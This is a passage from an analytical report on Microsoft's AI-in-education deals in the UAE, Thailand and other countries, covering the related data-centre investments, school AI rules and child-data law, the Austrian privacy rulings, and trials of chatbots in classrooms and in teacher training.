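|---|---|---|---|
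| Stake in G42 | $1.5 billion | None listed | $1.5 billion |
| Data centres and equipment | $4.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Local operating costs and cost of goods sold | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Total | $7.3 billion | $7.9 billion | $15.2 billion |

Microsoft called training a "core pillar" of the investment but gave no figure for its cost. This may be included in the operating costs or covered by Elevate's own budget. Either way, it is probably a very small part of the total, since most of the training is online courses.

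The data centres depend on chips that Microsoft can export from the United States only with a licence from the Commerce Department. Under the Biden administration it obtained licences that let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, in newer and much more powerful chips, bringing the total computing capacity allowed to almost four times the earlier level.

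Microsoft and G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, also signed a binding agreement on security, export controls and data protection after consulting the US and UAE governments. The business therefore needs the continuing approval of both governments. Training local teachers helps Microsoft show that people outside the company benefit from its presence. Microsoft presented "technology, talent, and trust" as three parts of one plan, but did not describe the training as a way to win approval.

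Microsoft estimated that 59.4 percent of the UAE's population already used generative AI, the highest share in the world, and said its difficulty there was keeping up with demand. This does not fit very well with the common explanation that technology companies train people to create demand for their data centres. If Microsoft's account is right, school training in the UAE has more influence on which company's AI people use than on whether they use AI at all.

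In September 2026, Microsoft said it would spend more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030. That sum covers both capital and operating spending, according to TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026). Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026) quotes an executive as saying Microsoft was "sustaining all the investments" it had planned. The $10 billion therefore probably includes much of the $7.9 billion already announced for the UAE, so the two figures should not be added together.

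Alef Education, which ran the 2026 course for UAE teachers with Microsoft, is also a Microsoft customer. It has moved its whole learning platform to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, with extra data controls from Core42, a G42 company. In an announcement published by Zawya, Alef said the platform serves about two million students in the UAE, Indonesia and Morocco. Alef also became an official Microsoft partner, which it said would bring "expanded commercial opportunities".

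This is the clearest documented link between the education programmes and Microsoft's cloud business, but the course cannot have led to the contract. The move took two years, so Alef must have started it by the end of 2024, well before the course and before Elevate existed. More likely, an existing business relationship made the training easier to organise.

### Data centres in Thailand

Microsoft has paired training with data centres in Thailand since at least May 2024, when, according to Microsoft (2026), it announced plans for cloud and AI infrastructure there alongside training for over 100,000 people. The training target soon rose to a million, while the facilities were still under construction in March 2026.

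That month Microsoft said it would spend more than $1 billion on the next stage, covering infrastructure and operations between 2026 and 2028. It announced partnerships with several large Thai companies, including Gulf Development, the conglomerate CP Group and the telecoms company True. On the same day it made Elevate for Educators available in Thailand. True also works with Google on AI courses for Thai students, so Microsoft's local cloud partners do not necessarily prefer its training.

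The argument that training creates customers for Microsoft's new data centres is stronger in Thailand than in the UAE, because a country where fewer people use AI has more potential customers. Microsoft said that roughly one in seven working-age people in developing countries used AI, compared with nearly one in four in richer ones, and presented training as a way to close that gap. It gave no separate figure for Thailand.

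Microsoft also works with the Thai government outside schools. It helped the Office of the Council of State, which works on the legal framework for AI, build a system on Azure that compares Thai laws with OECD standards. The office therefore uses Microsoft's technology while helping to shape the rules for AI. There is no evidence that this has influenced those rules, but the office's dual role is a good reason to publish the terms of such partnerships.

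### Agreements in other countries

Microsoft has made similar offers elsewhere, often when it announced or was building data centres:

| Country | Announced | For schools or students | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | September 2025 | A free year of Microsoft 365 Personal, with Copilot, for college students | None in this announcement |
| UAE | November 2025 | Mainly training, with Copilot for almost 10,000 people | $15.2 billion, 2023–2029 |
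| Saudi Arabia | February 2026 | Credentials for more than 500,000 educators | Data centres expected to open in 2026 |
| Thailand | March 2026 | Elevate for Educators | More than $1 billion, 2026–2028 |
| Singapore | April 2026 | A free year of Microsoft 365 Premium for more than 200,000 students | $5.5 billion, 2025–2029 |
| Philippines | August 2026 | Copilot for one million teachers | None in this announcement |

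Microsoft already had a strong position in Saudi education, with Microsoft 365 in schools and universities nationwide, and had supplied more than two-thirds of a national AI curriculum for the general public. The 500,000 credentials for educators count towards its Saudi target of three million people. Microsoft had also finished building three data centre sites in the country. Saudi teachers can therefore learn about Copilot from the company that supplies their school accounts and will run cloud services nearby.

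The Singapore offer was easy to misread. Microsoft (2026) began its announcement by promising every tertiary student "free Microsoft 365 Copilot", the name of the licence that institutions buy. It later explained that students would get 12 months of Microsoft 365 Premium, the subscription for individuals. More than 200,000 students at universities and vocational institutions can claim the offer, but each has to sign up, so the number who use it will be lower.

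The Philippine agreement covers more teachers than any other in the group. Microsoft (2026) promised Copilot to a million teachers but did not say which version, for how long or who would pay. Paid licences for all of them would cost $216 million a year at the academic list price. The free version, Copilot Chat, seems more likely, since Microsoft and the education department had already trained teachers on it that year. Nearly 75,000 people attended the main session live. Microsoft said the programme had "reached" more than 175,000 educators, but that was the number of registrations.

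These agreements suggest that Microsoft has moved from offering training towards giving people software. Most people covered by its UAE announcement were to get a course, while its main promise in Singapore and the Philippines was access to Copilot. Microsoft can announce software for everyone in a group more easily than a training target, because it can keep that promise by making accounts available.

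### American pledges and the teachers' union

The American offer was part of a White House campaign for AI education. In September 2025 Microsoft also promised $1.25 million in prizes for teachers, free AI courses on its LinkedIn site, and training for community college staff, as Smith and Roslansky set out. The prizes supported a presidential competition, so Microsoft was helping an administration whose approval it needed for its chip exports. There is no evidence that the government made its approval depend on this help.

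The day before Elevate launched, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy offers free training to all members, according to Education International's *Union-powered National Academy for AI Instruction* (2025). The union's president, Randi Weingarten, acknowledged to Singer that some of the companies were "in it for profit". Lois Weiner, a retired education professor and union member, was more critical, saying, "We aren't sitting at the table. We're the meal."

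Later events do not entirely support Weiner, since the money evidently did not stop the union from demanding limits. In May 2026 Weingarten called for a ban on AI that pupils use directly in elementary schools, which would deprive her union's sponsors of potential users. In September the AFT and Microsoft agreed on a privacy and safety standard for American schools. The standard prohibits Microsoft from training AI on student data, and school districts can write it into their contracts.

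The agreement also had commercial value for Microsoft, which sells to schools and so has an obvious interest in restoring trust in AI. The agreement came a week after New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI in its public schools (Gioino, 2026, *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate*). Smith said the protections would apply from 1 November to every district that Microsoft works with. By early December, about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding the standard to their contracts, according to Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools*. Justin Spelhaug, the president of Elevate, told Keierleber that AI was moving faster than the trust it needed.

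Kelly Clancy, a parent who had campaigned for the New York moratorium, called the standard "a giant nothingburger". The campaign group Fairplay was more positive about the privacy rules, but in its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026) it warned schools not to treat them as proof that AI products are safe or effective for children. The standard was written for American districts, and Microsoft does not appear to have offered it to schools in the UAE or Thailand.

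### Competition for schools

Microsoft also has to consider that its rivals may supply schools if it does not. OpenAI has an agreement in Kazakhstan, and xAI has one in El Salvador. OpenAI has also pledged to provide ChatGPT to teachers in government schools across India, Singer reported. In Florida, Miami-Dade's public schools introduced Google's Gemini for more than 100,000 high school students, while neighbouring Broward County chose Microsoft's Copilot for thousands of staff.

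Google's early lead in schools has proved valuable. Its Chromebook laptops made up 59 percent of the mobile devices shipped to American schools in 2025, according to figures cited by The Next Web. A company that waits until schools have chosen an AI assistant may find that assistant as hard to replace as the Chromebook.

This competition gives ministries some bargaining power, which Estonia used when it pressed American companies to adapt their chatbots to its schools. Several suppliers already compete in the UAE and Thailand, so both countries could ask for similar changes, as well as published contract terms and a fixed price after any free period.

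## Rules and safeguards for pupils who use AI

Microsoft's age limits and settings cover only its own products. A government can also protect pupils by setting rules for schools, whichever company supplies the software. The UAE issued several sets of rules and advice in 2026, and Thailand published an AI manual for schools in 2025.

### The UAE's guide for parents

On 26 November 2026 the Ministry of Education and the office of the AI minister, Microsoft's partner in the national training plan, published a guide to AI in education for parents. It explains terms such as machine learning, describes the AI subject in public schools and answers common questions, according to Al Bayan's *"التربية" تطلق دليلاً وطنياً لأولياء الأمور حول الذكاء الاصطناعي في التعليم* (2026). The ministry recommends that children start using generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images) at 13,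 according to Aletihad's *«التربية والتعليم» توصي باستخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي من سن 13 عاماً* (2026).

The guide deals with how AI affects children's thinking, social and emotional life, physical health and ethical development. The risks it covers include inaccurate answers, loss of privacy, dishonest schoolwork, and so much time on devices that children think less for themselves and see less of other people.

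Its most specific advice is about personal data. Ata's *Does your child use AI?* lists seven kinds of information that children and parents should not give to an AI tool: personal information, school passwords, identity card numbers, photographs, locations, private family matters and sensitive school data. A child can easily reveal some of these by accident in a long chatbot conversation. The ministry also asks parents to tell the school immediately about cyberbullying, hacking or misuse of data.

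The ministry issued guidelines on homework and projects at the same time, as Halawa (2026) reported in *UAE issues AI guidelines for school assignments and projects*. Its classroom rules from earlier in the year forbid pupils to present AI-generated work as their own without telling the teacher or getting approval first. Pupils also may not copy or rephrase an AI answer they do not understand.

Some of the uses suggested in the parents' guide fit these rules better than others. The guide suggests having a chatbot write ten mathematics questions for a grade 8 pupil to practise on, which leaves the work to the pupil. It also suggests having a chatbot review a geography essay, find the language errors and improve the explanations. A pupil who accepts every improvement could hand in an essay that is largely the chatbot's, so it matters a great deal whether teachers enforce the disclosure rule.

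Copilot is one of 12 tools in the guide, according to Ata's *From ChatGPT to Canva*. The other general assistants and models are ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Manus AI and Falcon, which was developed in the UAE. Perplexity and NotebookLM help with research, Canva and ImagineArt make pictures, Suno makes music and Lovable builds apps. Being listed gives Microsoft official recognition but no advantage over its main rivals.

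### Binding rules for UAE schools

The guide is advice for families. Schools already had stricter rules:

| Issued by | Rules | Who they cover | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Education | Classroom manual on generative AI | Public schools; unclear for some private schools | Issued by February 2026 |
| Ministry of Education | Ban on unapproved digital tools | Government schools | In force for 2026–27 |
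| ADEK | School Digital Policy | Schools in Abu Dhabi | Compliance due since autumn 2025 |
| KHDA | Safeguarding framework | Private schools, nurseries and colleges in Dubai | Being phased in over up to 12 months |
| KHDA | AI policy | Private schools in Dubai | Planned for 2027 |

Education Middle East's *UAE issues new AI guidelines for schools, use for under-13 students* (2026) reported on the classroom manual on 14 February. In it, the ministry prohibits generative AI for pupils under 13 or below Year 7, and for everyone in exams, according to Ata in *UAE sets strict new rules on generative AI in schools*. Older pupils may use it only under a teacher's supervision. The two age limits do not quite match, because children in British-curriculum schools start Year 7 at 11, and an 11-year-old in that year would apparently still be too young to use it.

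The ministry deals with pupils' violations of the manual under its student conduct regulations, according to Communicate's *UAE Bans AI Use for Students Under 13 in Schools*. The manual also requires teachers to check that AI material is accurate and suitable for the age group before using it in class.

The ministry bans anyone from entering personal data about pupils, parents or teachers, including names, into an AI system. This could cause difficulties for Microsoft's paid Copilot, which draws on school emails and documents that are full of names. The ministry may have meant the ban to cover only what people type into an outside chatbot, but the rule as Ata reported it has no exception for approved products. Teachers also need everyone's explicit consent before they use AI to record or transcribe a lesson.

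In an annex, the ministry approved four platforms: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude (Ata, in *Which AI tools can students use in UAE schools?*). It bans unapproved platforms in class and does not let anyone create outside accounts for pupils without permission. The second rule probably helps Microsoft and Google, because many schools already have accounts with them.

It is unclear how the annex relates to the 12 tools in the parents' guide. The guide encourages families to choose applications that the school or ministry has approved or recommended, so a parent could reasonably assume all 12 are approved. Government schools still have to check them against the ministry's authorised list, because for 2026–27 the ministry barred these schools from using free or general digital tools that are not on it, tbreak reported, citing Gulf News. Teachers can submit a new tool for evaluation, which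 covers privacy, child protection, Arabic support and fit with the curriculum. A free Microsoft product would presumably need this approval too.

### Private schools and their regulators

About three in four pupils attend private schools, so it matters whether the ministry's manual binds these schools too. Some of them follow it. In *4 منصات ذكاء اصطناعي للتعلّم والتدريس في مدارس خاصة*, Ibrahim (2026) reports that private schools teaching the ministry's curriculum said they had adopted the four approved platforms and were redesigning homework, projects and assessment as a result. One educator, Walid Lafi, said pupils could use the platforms only with a teacher's direct permission.

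But other private schools were using a different list. In late February, less than two weeks after the manual became public, Khaleej Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini in UAE classrooms* (2026) named Leonardo AI and Gizmo AI among the platforms approved for supervised use, though neither is in the ministry's annex. These schools may not have adjusted to the manual yet, or schools with foreign curricula may treat it as guidance. GEMS, whose schools mostly teach foreign curricula, has adopted the same age limit as the manual and does not plan to let children under 13 use AI in class.

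Schools also struggle to enforce the rules. In *إجراءات مدرسية لضبط استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي في الصفوف*, principals and teachers told Ibrahim (2026) that blocking websites was not enough, because pupils can reach AI tools on their own devices and networks. They wanted schools to move from banning the tools to managing their use. In the first week of term, schools had tightened controls for under-13s and were reviewing how they set homework.

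Abu Dhabi's private schools have had binding rules for longer. The *School Digital Policy* (2024) from the regulator, ADEK, requires every school to set standards for academic honesty, the use of AI, and uploading pupils' data to outside applications. Schools must also assess the risks of each supplier, including how it handles data and whether it complies with the federal data protection law of 2021. ADEK's *School Compliance Policy* (2024) covers what happens when a school breaks the rules.

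Schools in Abu Dhabi must publish their method for choosing suppliers on their websites, in Arabic and English or their language of instruction. Parents can therefore see how a school is supposed to check Microsoft. The policy sets no minimum age for using AI.

KHDA is still working on rules for Dubai schools. *Dubai schools to receive new rules on AI use for children* (Abigael, 2026) reported in October that the rules would arrive in 2027 and cover the age at which children should start using technology. KHDA wants to prepare pupils for a digital world but prevent excessive or inappropriate use. TAG 91.1's *KHDA to launch AI policy for Dubai schools in 2027* describes a standard policy containing guidelines on ethical use, so it is unclear how much of it schools will have to follow.

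KHDA's new mandatory safeguarding framework deals with harm to children rather than homework. It covers misuse of AI, manipulated content and digital coercion, as well as older problems such as bullying (Husain, in *AI Misuse, online grooming, and abuse*). For example, if pupils made a fake video of a classmate, the school would have to respond under the framework. The head of each school answers directly to KHDA for compliance.

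### Children's data under UAE law

A UAE federal law on children's digital safety applies to the companies themselves. It came into force on 1 January 2026, and the authorities can fully enforce it from January 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *UAE issues new child digital safety law*. An online platform may not process the personal data of a child under 13 unless a parent or guardian explicitly consents. It must also explain how it uses the data, strictly limit access to it, and not use it for targeted advertising or commercial profiling.

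The Cabinet can exempt educational platforms from this prohibition, provided they still protect children's safety and privacy (UAE Legislation's *UAE Government Issues a Federal Decree-Law on Child Digital Safety* (2025)). No exemption for Microsoft appears to have been announced. Copilot would rarely need one if schools respected the age limit. The Learning Accelerators are more likely to be affected, because Reading Progress stores recordings of pupils reading aloud, many of them under 13.

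The law also requires parents to supervise their children's use of digital platforms and forbids them from creating accounts for their children on unsuitable ones. The government has not yet decided how it will classify platforms by risk, so parents cannot tell whether a chatbot account for a 12-year-old will break the law or only go against the ministry's advice.

### Thailand's manual and data protection law

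OBEC, the education ministry's office for state schools, published the Thai government's *AI User Manual* (2025) for teachers, students, schools and parents. The UAE addressed schools and families in separate documents. A user manual is normally guidance rather than law, and Thailand does not appear to have a national ban on generative AI for younger pupils. Thailand's planned AI literacy lessons start in grade 4, at about age nine, but teachers can explain how chatbots make mistakes without letting pupils use one.

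Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act, in full force since June 2022, protects pupils' personal data and applies to schools and the companies that process data for them. A school that relies on consent to use the data of a child under ten must get it from a parent. A state school may be able to rely on its public duties instead, and would then not have to ask each family.

Without a national minimum age, the companies' own age limits matter more. Microsoft wanted to reach high school students through the national learning platform. These students are mostly 15 to 18, so nearly all are old enough to use its school products.

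### Microsoft's age limits and controls

Microsoft sets a minimum age of 13 for students using Copilot Chat or the paid academic licence, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Intros New AI-Powered Teaching and Learning Tools* (2025). This matches the UAE ministry's limit and means that most GEMS pupils are too young to use Copilot at school. Parents are mainly responsible for limiting use of the consumer version at home.

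Schools can also restrict what older pupils do with Copilot, mainly by limiting them to Study and Learn, a mode with flashcards, quizzes and practice exercises that encourages pupils to work through a problem. Microsoft explained in its December 2026 guide, Understanding AI for Schools, that administrators can set this limit. It also blocks the general Copilot features, including in Microsoft's Edge browser (THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026)).

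This setting is useful, but administrators have to turn it on. A pupil can also ask another chatbot on a phone for the answer. Neither Microsoft nor its partners appear to have announced whether GEMS or other UAE schools use the setting.

The new guide builds on the privacy standard that Microsoft agreed with the American teachers' union. The standard bans the use of students' and teachers' data to train AI. Microsoft may not sell the data or use it for unrelated purposes, and schools decide how long to keep it. According to the union, a district that has added these terms to its contract can end the agreement and seek damages if Microsoft breaks them.

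Microsoft says Copilot Chat comes with "enterprise data protection" for schools generally, so protection in the UAE and Thailand may be similar in practice to that in American schools. But an American district can ask a court to enforce a specific clause, and Emirati and Thai schools may not be able to.

In October 2025 Microsoft announced that it would store and process Microsoft 365 Copilot interactions in its Dubai and Abu Dhabi data centres from early 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Agreements flood in with Gitex in full swing* (2025). Microsoft aimed the plan at government bodies, did not mention schools, and named only the paid product. Pupils' questions may therefore leave the UAE when private schools use the free Copilot Chat.

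Storing data in the UAE can make it easier for UAE authorities to apply their own law and harder for foreign authorities to demand the data. It does not limit what a company does with the data, which depends on the contract and on whether anyone checks that the company follows it.

### The Austrian decisions on Microsoft 365 Education

Austria's data protection authority has examined Microsoft 365 Education, the school version of the Office programs, in two cases that the privacy group noyb brought in June 2024. The first began when a pupil's father asked what data Microsoft held about his child. Microsoft referred the family to the school, which could provide very little because it had no access to the data Microsoft held, according to Techzine's *Microsoft 365 Education violates GDPR*.

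In October 2025 the authority ordered Microsoft to give the family access to the data. According to noyb, the authority also found that the company had illegally tracked students with cookies, small files that a website stores on a user's device. *Austria finds Microsoft 'illegally' tracked students* (2025) reported that the authority confirmed to AFP that it had issued a decision but gave no details. CyberInsider's *Austrian DPA finds Microsoft 365 illegally tracked students* reported that the authority held Microsoft, the school and the education ministry jointly responsible.

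In its second decision, dated 21 January 2026, the authority found that Microsoft had no legal basis for processing the pupil's data through the cookies and gave it four weeks to stop using cookies that were not technically necessary. noyb (2026) wrote that, according to Microsoft's own documentation, the cookies analysed users' behaviour, collected browser data and served advertising. This does not prove that the child ever saw a targeted advertisement.

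Microsoft responded to both decisions by saying that Microsoft 365 for Education "meets all required data protection standards" and that schools could lawfully keep using it. In January it told AFP that it was reviewing the decision (*Austria orders Microsoft to stop tracking school children, say privacy campaigners*). It had also argued that its Irish subsidiary was responsible for the product in Europe, but the Austrian authority rejected this because Microsoft made the key decisions in the United States (CADE's *Austrian watchdog orders Microsoft to stop tracking schoolchildren in Microsoft 365 Education*).

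The decisions concerned cookies, not Copilot, so they do not contradict Microsoft's promise about AI training. European data protection law does not normally cover a school in Dubai or Bangkok. But a company can keep a promise not to train AI on pupils' data and still collect that data for another purpose, so a school needs answers about both AI training and other data collection.

The Austrian school and Austria's education ministry both said they had not known about the cookies. If a national ministry missed them, an ordinary school could easily miss them too, yet ADEK expects each Abu Dhabi school to assess how its suppliers handle data. ADEK, KHDA or Thailand's education ministry could have specialists test the software once for all their schools and publish the results.

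### Estonia and Iceland

Two small European countries introduced AI in 2025–26 in ways that gave schools more control from the start. Estonia's programme, AI Leap, covers teachers and high school students. It followed a poll in which more than 90 percent of high school students said they already used chatbots for schoolwork. Singer reported that researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to change the company's Estonian-language service for schools so that it would answer pupils' queries with questions.

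In Estonia's programme, a pupil who asks the chatbot why the First World War began might get a question about Europe's alliances instead of a finished paragraph. Microsoft's Study and Learn mode has a similar aim, but schools using Copilot choose from the settings Microsoft provides, whereas Estonia's researchers helped decide how the Estonian chatbot should behave. Estonian pupils can still use an ordinary chatbot at home, so the programme also teaches them about the limits, biases and risks of AI.

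Iceland began with teachers only. Several hundred of them tried Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude for tasks such as lesson planning, and the University of Iceland was to study how they used the chatbots. Pupils would not use the chatbots for the time being, partly because officials feared that pupils would think less for themselves. One English teacher made vocabulary games from her own word lists and checked the games for mistakes before giving them to her class.

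Thailand's AI for Teachers also started with teachers, but on a far larger scale and with little outside research. Iceland's approach is slower and would be hard to copy in a country with half a million teachers. Thailand could still have asked a university to follow a few hundred of the trained teachers, at little cost and without delaying the course.

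## What is known about AI and learning

Microsoft and its partners have counted the people they trained and have surveyed some of the teachers, but they do not appear to have published any test of what pupils learned. The best evidence on learning comes from research elsewhere. A Stanford University review from November 2026, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education and found only 52 that gave fairly reliable evidence of AI's effects. None of those 52 papers evaluated Microsoft's programmes in the UAE or Thailand.

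An outside evaluation of those programmes could still exist. The review covers papers only up to June 2026, mostly drafts that researchers had posted online, and omits at least one relevant trial, of Copilot in Nigerian schools. It could easily have missed any report by a Thai university on AI for Teachers too.

Of the 52 studies, 42 are about students using AI and 12 are about teachers; two of these are about both. Much of the research on students took place at universities. Walker and colleagues concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it does the work for them, but that neither use helps consistently. They could not say whether any gains last.

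Nearly all of these studies test AI as a tool for learning or teaching something else, such as algebra or essay writing. Microsoft mostly promised pupils in the two countries lessons about AI. The research is therefore more relevant to what may happen afterwards, when pupils and teachers use the tools, than to the lessons themselves.

### Copilot lessons in Nigeria

The closest test of Microsoft's product took place in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. The World Bank paper *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes an after-school English course for students of about 15. The course offered two 90-minute sessions a week for six weeks, or 18 hours in all. Students shared a computer in pairs and used the free version of Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

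Teachers played a large part. After three days of training, they began each session with a prompt on a curriculum topic. The prompts were written so that Copilot would act as a tutor instead of simply giving answers. Each pair then continued the conversation while the teacher walked around and kept the students on task. At the end, the teacher encouraged the class to discuss what they had learned and where they had struggled.

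The researchers assigned places by lottery among students who had volunteered. In the final test, those who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) A gain of this size would move an average student ahead of about nine more people in a group of 100. The students who won a place also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the school's own English exam, although it covered more than the after-school lessons.

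The largest gain, 0.31 standard deviations, was in knowledge of AI, which is what many of the UAE and Thai courses aim to teach. This result suggests that 15-year-olds can learn some of the basics in 18 hours with a teacher's help. The test was multiple choice, so it could not measure whether they would spot a mistake in a real conversation with a chatbot.

De Simone and colleagues calculated that the overall gain was equivalent to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling in Nigeria. The figure is large partly because, by the same calculation, a Nigerian student normally improves by only about 0.16 standard deviations in a year. In a school where students learn faster, the same gain would equal much less schooling.

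The main weakness of the trial is that students who lost the draw got nothing in place of the lessons. It therefore compared 18 extra hours of English with a teacher and Copilot to no extra hours. The researchers doubt that the additional time with teachers explains the gain, because human tutoring has little effect in large groups. They may be right, but confirming it would require a group that had the same hours with a teacher and no AI, which they recommend for future trials.

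Many students also missed the final test. It was taken by 422 of the 657 students who won a place and 337 of the 671 who did not win one. When the researchers allowed for this difference in attendance, the gain in English stayed between 0.19 and 0.24 standard deviations, but one of their adjustments cut the gain in the school exam to 0.13. The result also depends heavily on one large school, which had about a third of the students. Without it, the gain on the whole test falls from 0.31 to 0.16. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reproduced every result in the paper for the World Bank, so the calculations are sound, but nobody can know how the missing students would have scored.

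Students who already had better marks or came from better-off families gained more. For some of the poorer students, the sessions were among their first experiences of using a computer. Thai officials hope that AI training for teachers will give all pupils equal opportunities, but lessons like these could raise all pupils' scores and still widen the gap between them.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone that avoided the problem of extra hours. The researchers asked teachers to use a study mode of Google's chatbot in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. As in Nigeria, pupils worked in pairs on tasks that their teachers had chosen. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with classes that had ordinary lessons. Google was testing its own product, and the size of the gain is rather uncertain because the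 trial included only 48 classes. But together the two trials are reasonable evidence that a widely available chatbot can help pupils learn when a teacher runs the lesson.

A school in Dubai or Bangkok could copy the Nigerian course fairly easily. The course cost about $48 per student and used a free tool, and 15-year-olds are old enough to use Copilot under Microsoft's rules. However, Microsoft does not appear to have announced a similar regular series of guided lessons in either country.

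### Mathematics practice in Turkey

Results can be much worse when students decide for themselves how to use a chatbot. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this at a large Turkish high school. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the results in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

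Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. Others used a version with safeguards, which gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers. A third group had no AI. All of them then took a test without it. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results:

| Chatbot used | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test, compared with no AI |
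|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48 percent more | 17 percent lower |
| With safeguards | 127 percent more | About the same |

A teacher who saw only the practice work would have concluded that both chatbots were a great success. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

The safeguards largely prevented the harm. Students with the safer chatbot solved more than twice as many practice problems as those without AI, but did no better in the test. This result supports restricting how pupils use a chatbot for homework, but it is weak support for buying one.

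Microsoft's Study and Learn mode also tries to make pupils work through a problem. It may not work as well as the Turkish version, whose hints came from teachers who knew the exercises. Hints are also not always better than answers. In a trial covered by the Stanford review, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that American college students learned more when a chatbot immediately gave them the answer and an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints.

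An ordinary chatbot can also help. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without it straight afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The first test had only five questions, so the initial gain was about a third of a question per student.

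Gains lasted for students who asked the chatbot to explain things and faded for those who had it write the essay. This may explain why the results differ from those in Turkey, where students could type in a mathematics exercise and get the answer. But the evidence is limited, because only 9 percent of the students who used AI, probably about seven people, relied on it mainly to do the writing.

Pupils' opinions are a poor guide to what works. In a trial in England with 344 pupils aged 14 and 15, Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) found that pupils who took notes on a text understood and remembered more than those who only discussed it with a chatbot, but the pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. Teachers can presumably make the same mistake, so this is another reason to be cautious about Microsoft's survey of Thai teachers.

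Adding an AI tutor to software that pupils already use may make little difference. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) tried this with 6,997 pupils in 20 American middle schools. According to Walker and colleagues, the pupils worked through fewer mathematics questions with the tutor and learned no more overall.

A 2025 study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University often comes up in this debate. Singer cited it as finding that popular chatbots may diminish critical thinking. The researchers surveyed knowledge workers, whose jobs mainly involve handling information, about their own habits when using AI. They did not test pupils, and a survey of habits cannot show that anyone's ability to think has declined. Someone who barely checks an AI summary of a routine meeting, for example, may be making a sensible choice.

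Adults at work have usually already learned to do the tasks they give to AI, whereas a pupil writes an essay mainly to learn how to write and think. Having AI write the essay could therefore harm a child more than the survey suggests. The Turkish experiment is much better evidence for that concern, because it measured what students could do after they lost access to the chatbot.

### Trials of AI training for teachers

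Most of what these programmes have reported delivering to schools is teacher training, and one of the best trials of such training used Copilot. *Not Faster, but Better* (Glave, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,269 sixth-grade teachers across all 390 public schools in Lima, Peru, that have a sixth grade. Teachers in about half of the schools were offered a day of training, a Copilot licence and eight months of follow-up through WhatsApp. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute helped fund the trial.

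The one-day course covered how AI works and how to use it responsibly. Teachers also practised tasks such as adapting a lesson for pupils at different levels and writing to parents. It was less than half as long as the full Thai course but took place in person, and the follow-up gave teachers somewhere to ask for help.

The training greatly increased AI use but saved teachers no time on any of their main tasks. It made them better at writing prompts, according to graders who did not know which teachers had taken the course. They also got better at noticing weak answers from AI. Older teachers, who had started with the weakest skills, improved most.

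The lack of any time saving was surprising because Ezequiel Molina, a World Bank economist and one of the researchers, had told Microsoft that he and his colleagues thought AI could help teachers design "better and faster lessons". One possible explanation is that teachers who finish a worksheet early make a second one or spend the time checking the first.

In Microsoft's Thai survey, teachers estimated that they saved four hours a week. The Peruvian teachers also reported their own working time, but the researchers could compare their answers with those of teachers who had not been offered the course. In a trial with 259 science teachers in England, Roy and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT and a guide to using it saved 25 minutes a week on preparing lessons, with no loss of quality. That is about a tenth of the Thai figure, although the Thai teachers may have counted paperwork and marking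 as well. Some saving is plausible, but four hours is probably too high for a typical teacher.

It is still unclear whether the Peruvian training helped pupils. The trial's registration, *AI in the Classroom* (Lopez, Molina and Zarate, 2025), lists pupils' mathematics and reading scores among the main outcomes, but those results do not appear to be public yet. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (July 2026) called the effect of the Bank's Peruvian AI projects on learning the "central open question".

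A Turkish trial of an AI assistant for teachers measured the effects on pupils, which were not encouraging. For *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave the assistant to some teachers at a chain of private schools, while the others taught as usual. The trial lasted ten weeks in spring 2025 and involved 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*.

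Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their lessons less enjoyable, interesting and important, although nobody had told them about the AI. Their motivation fell slightly, by 0.11 standard deviations. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among pupils whose teachers had weaker results before the trial.

These findings are particularly relevant to GEMS, another private school group, because it has AI agents for lesson planning. The Turkish assistant was adapted to the national curriculum, and teachers used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revised this material while weaker ones used it unchanged, but he could not confirm this because the researchers did not observe lessons. Teachers in the trial's other group could also use AI products they chose themselves, so the trial does not show what would happen if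 teachers used no AI.

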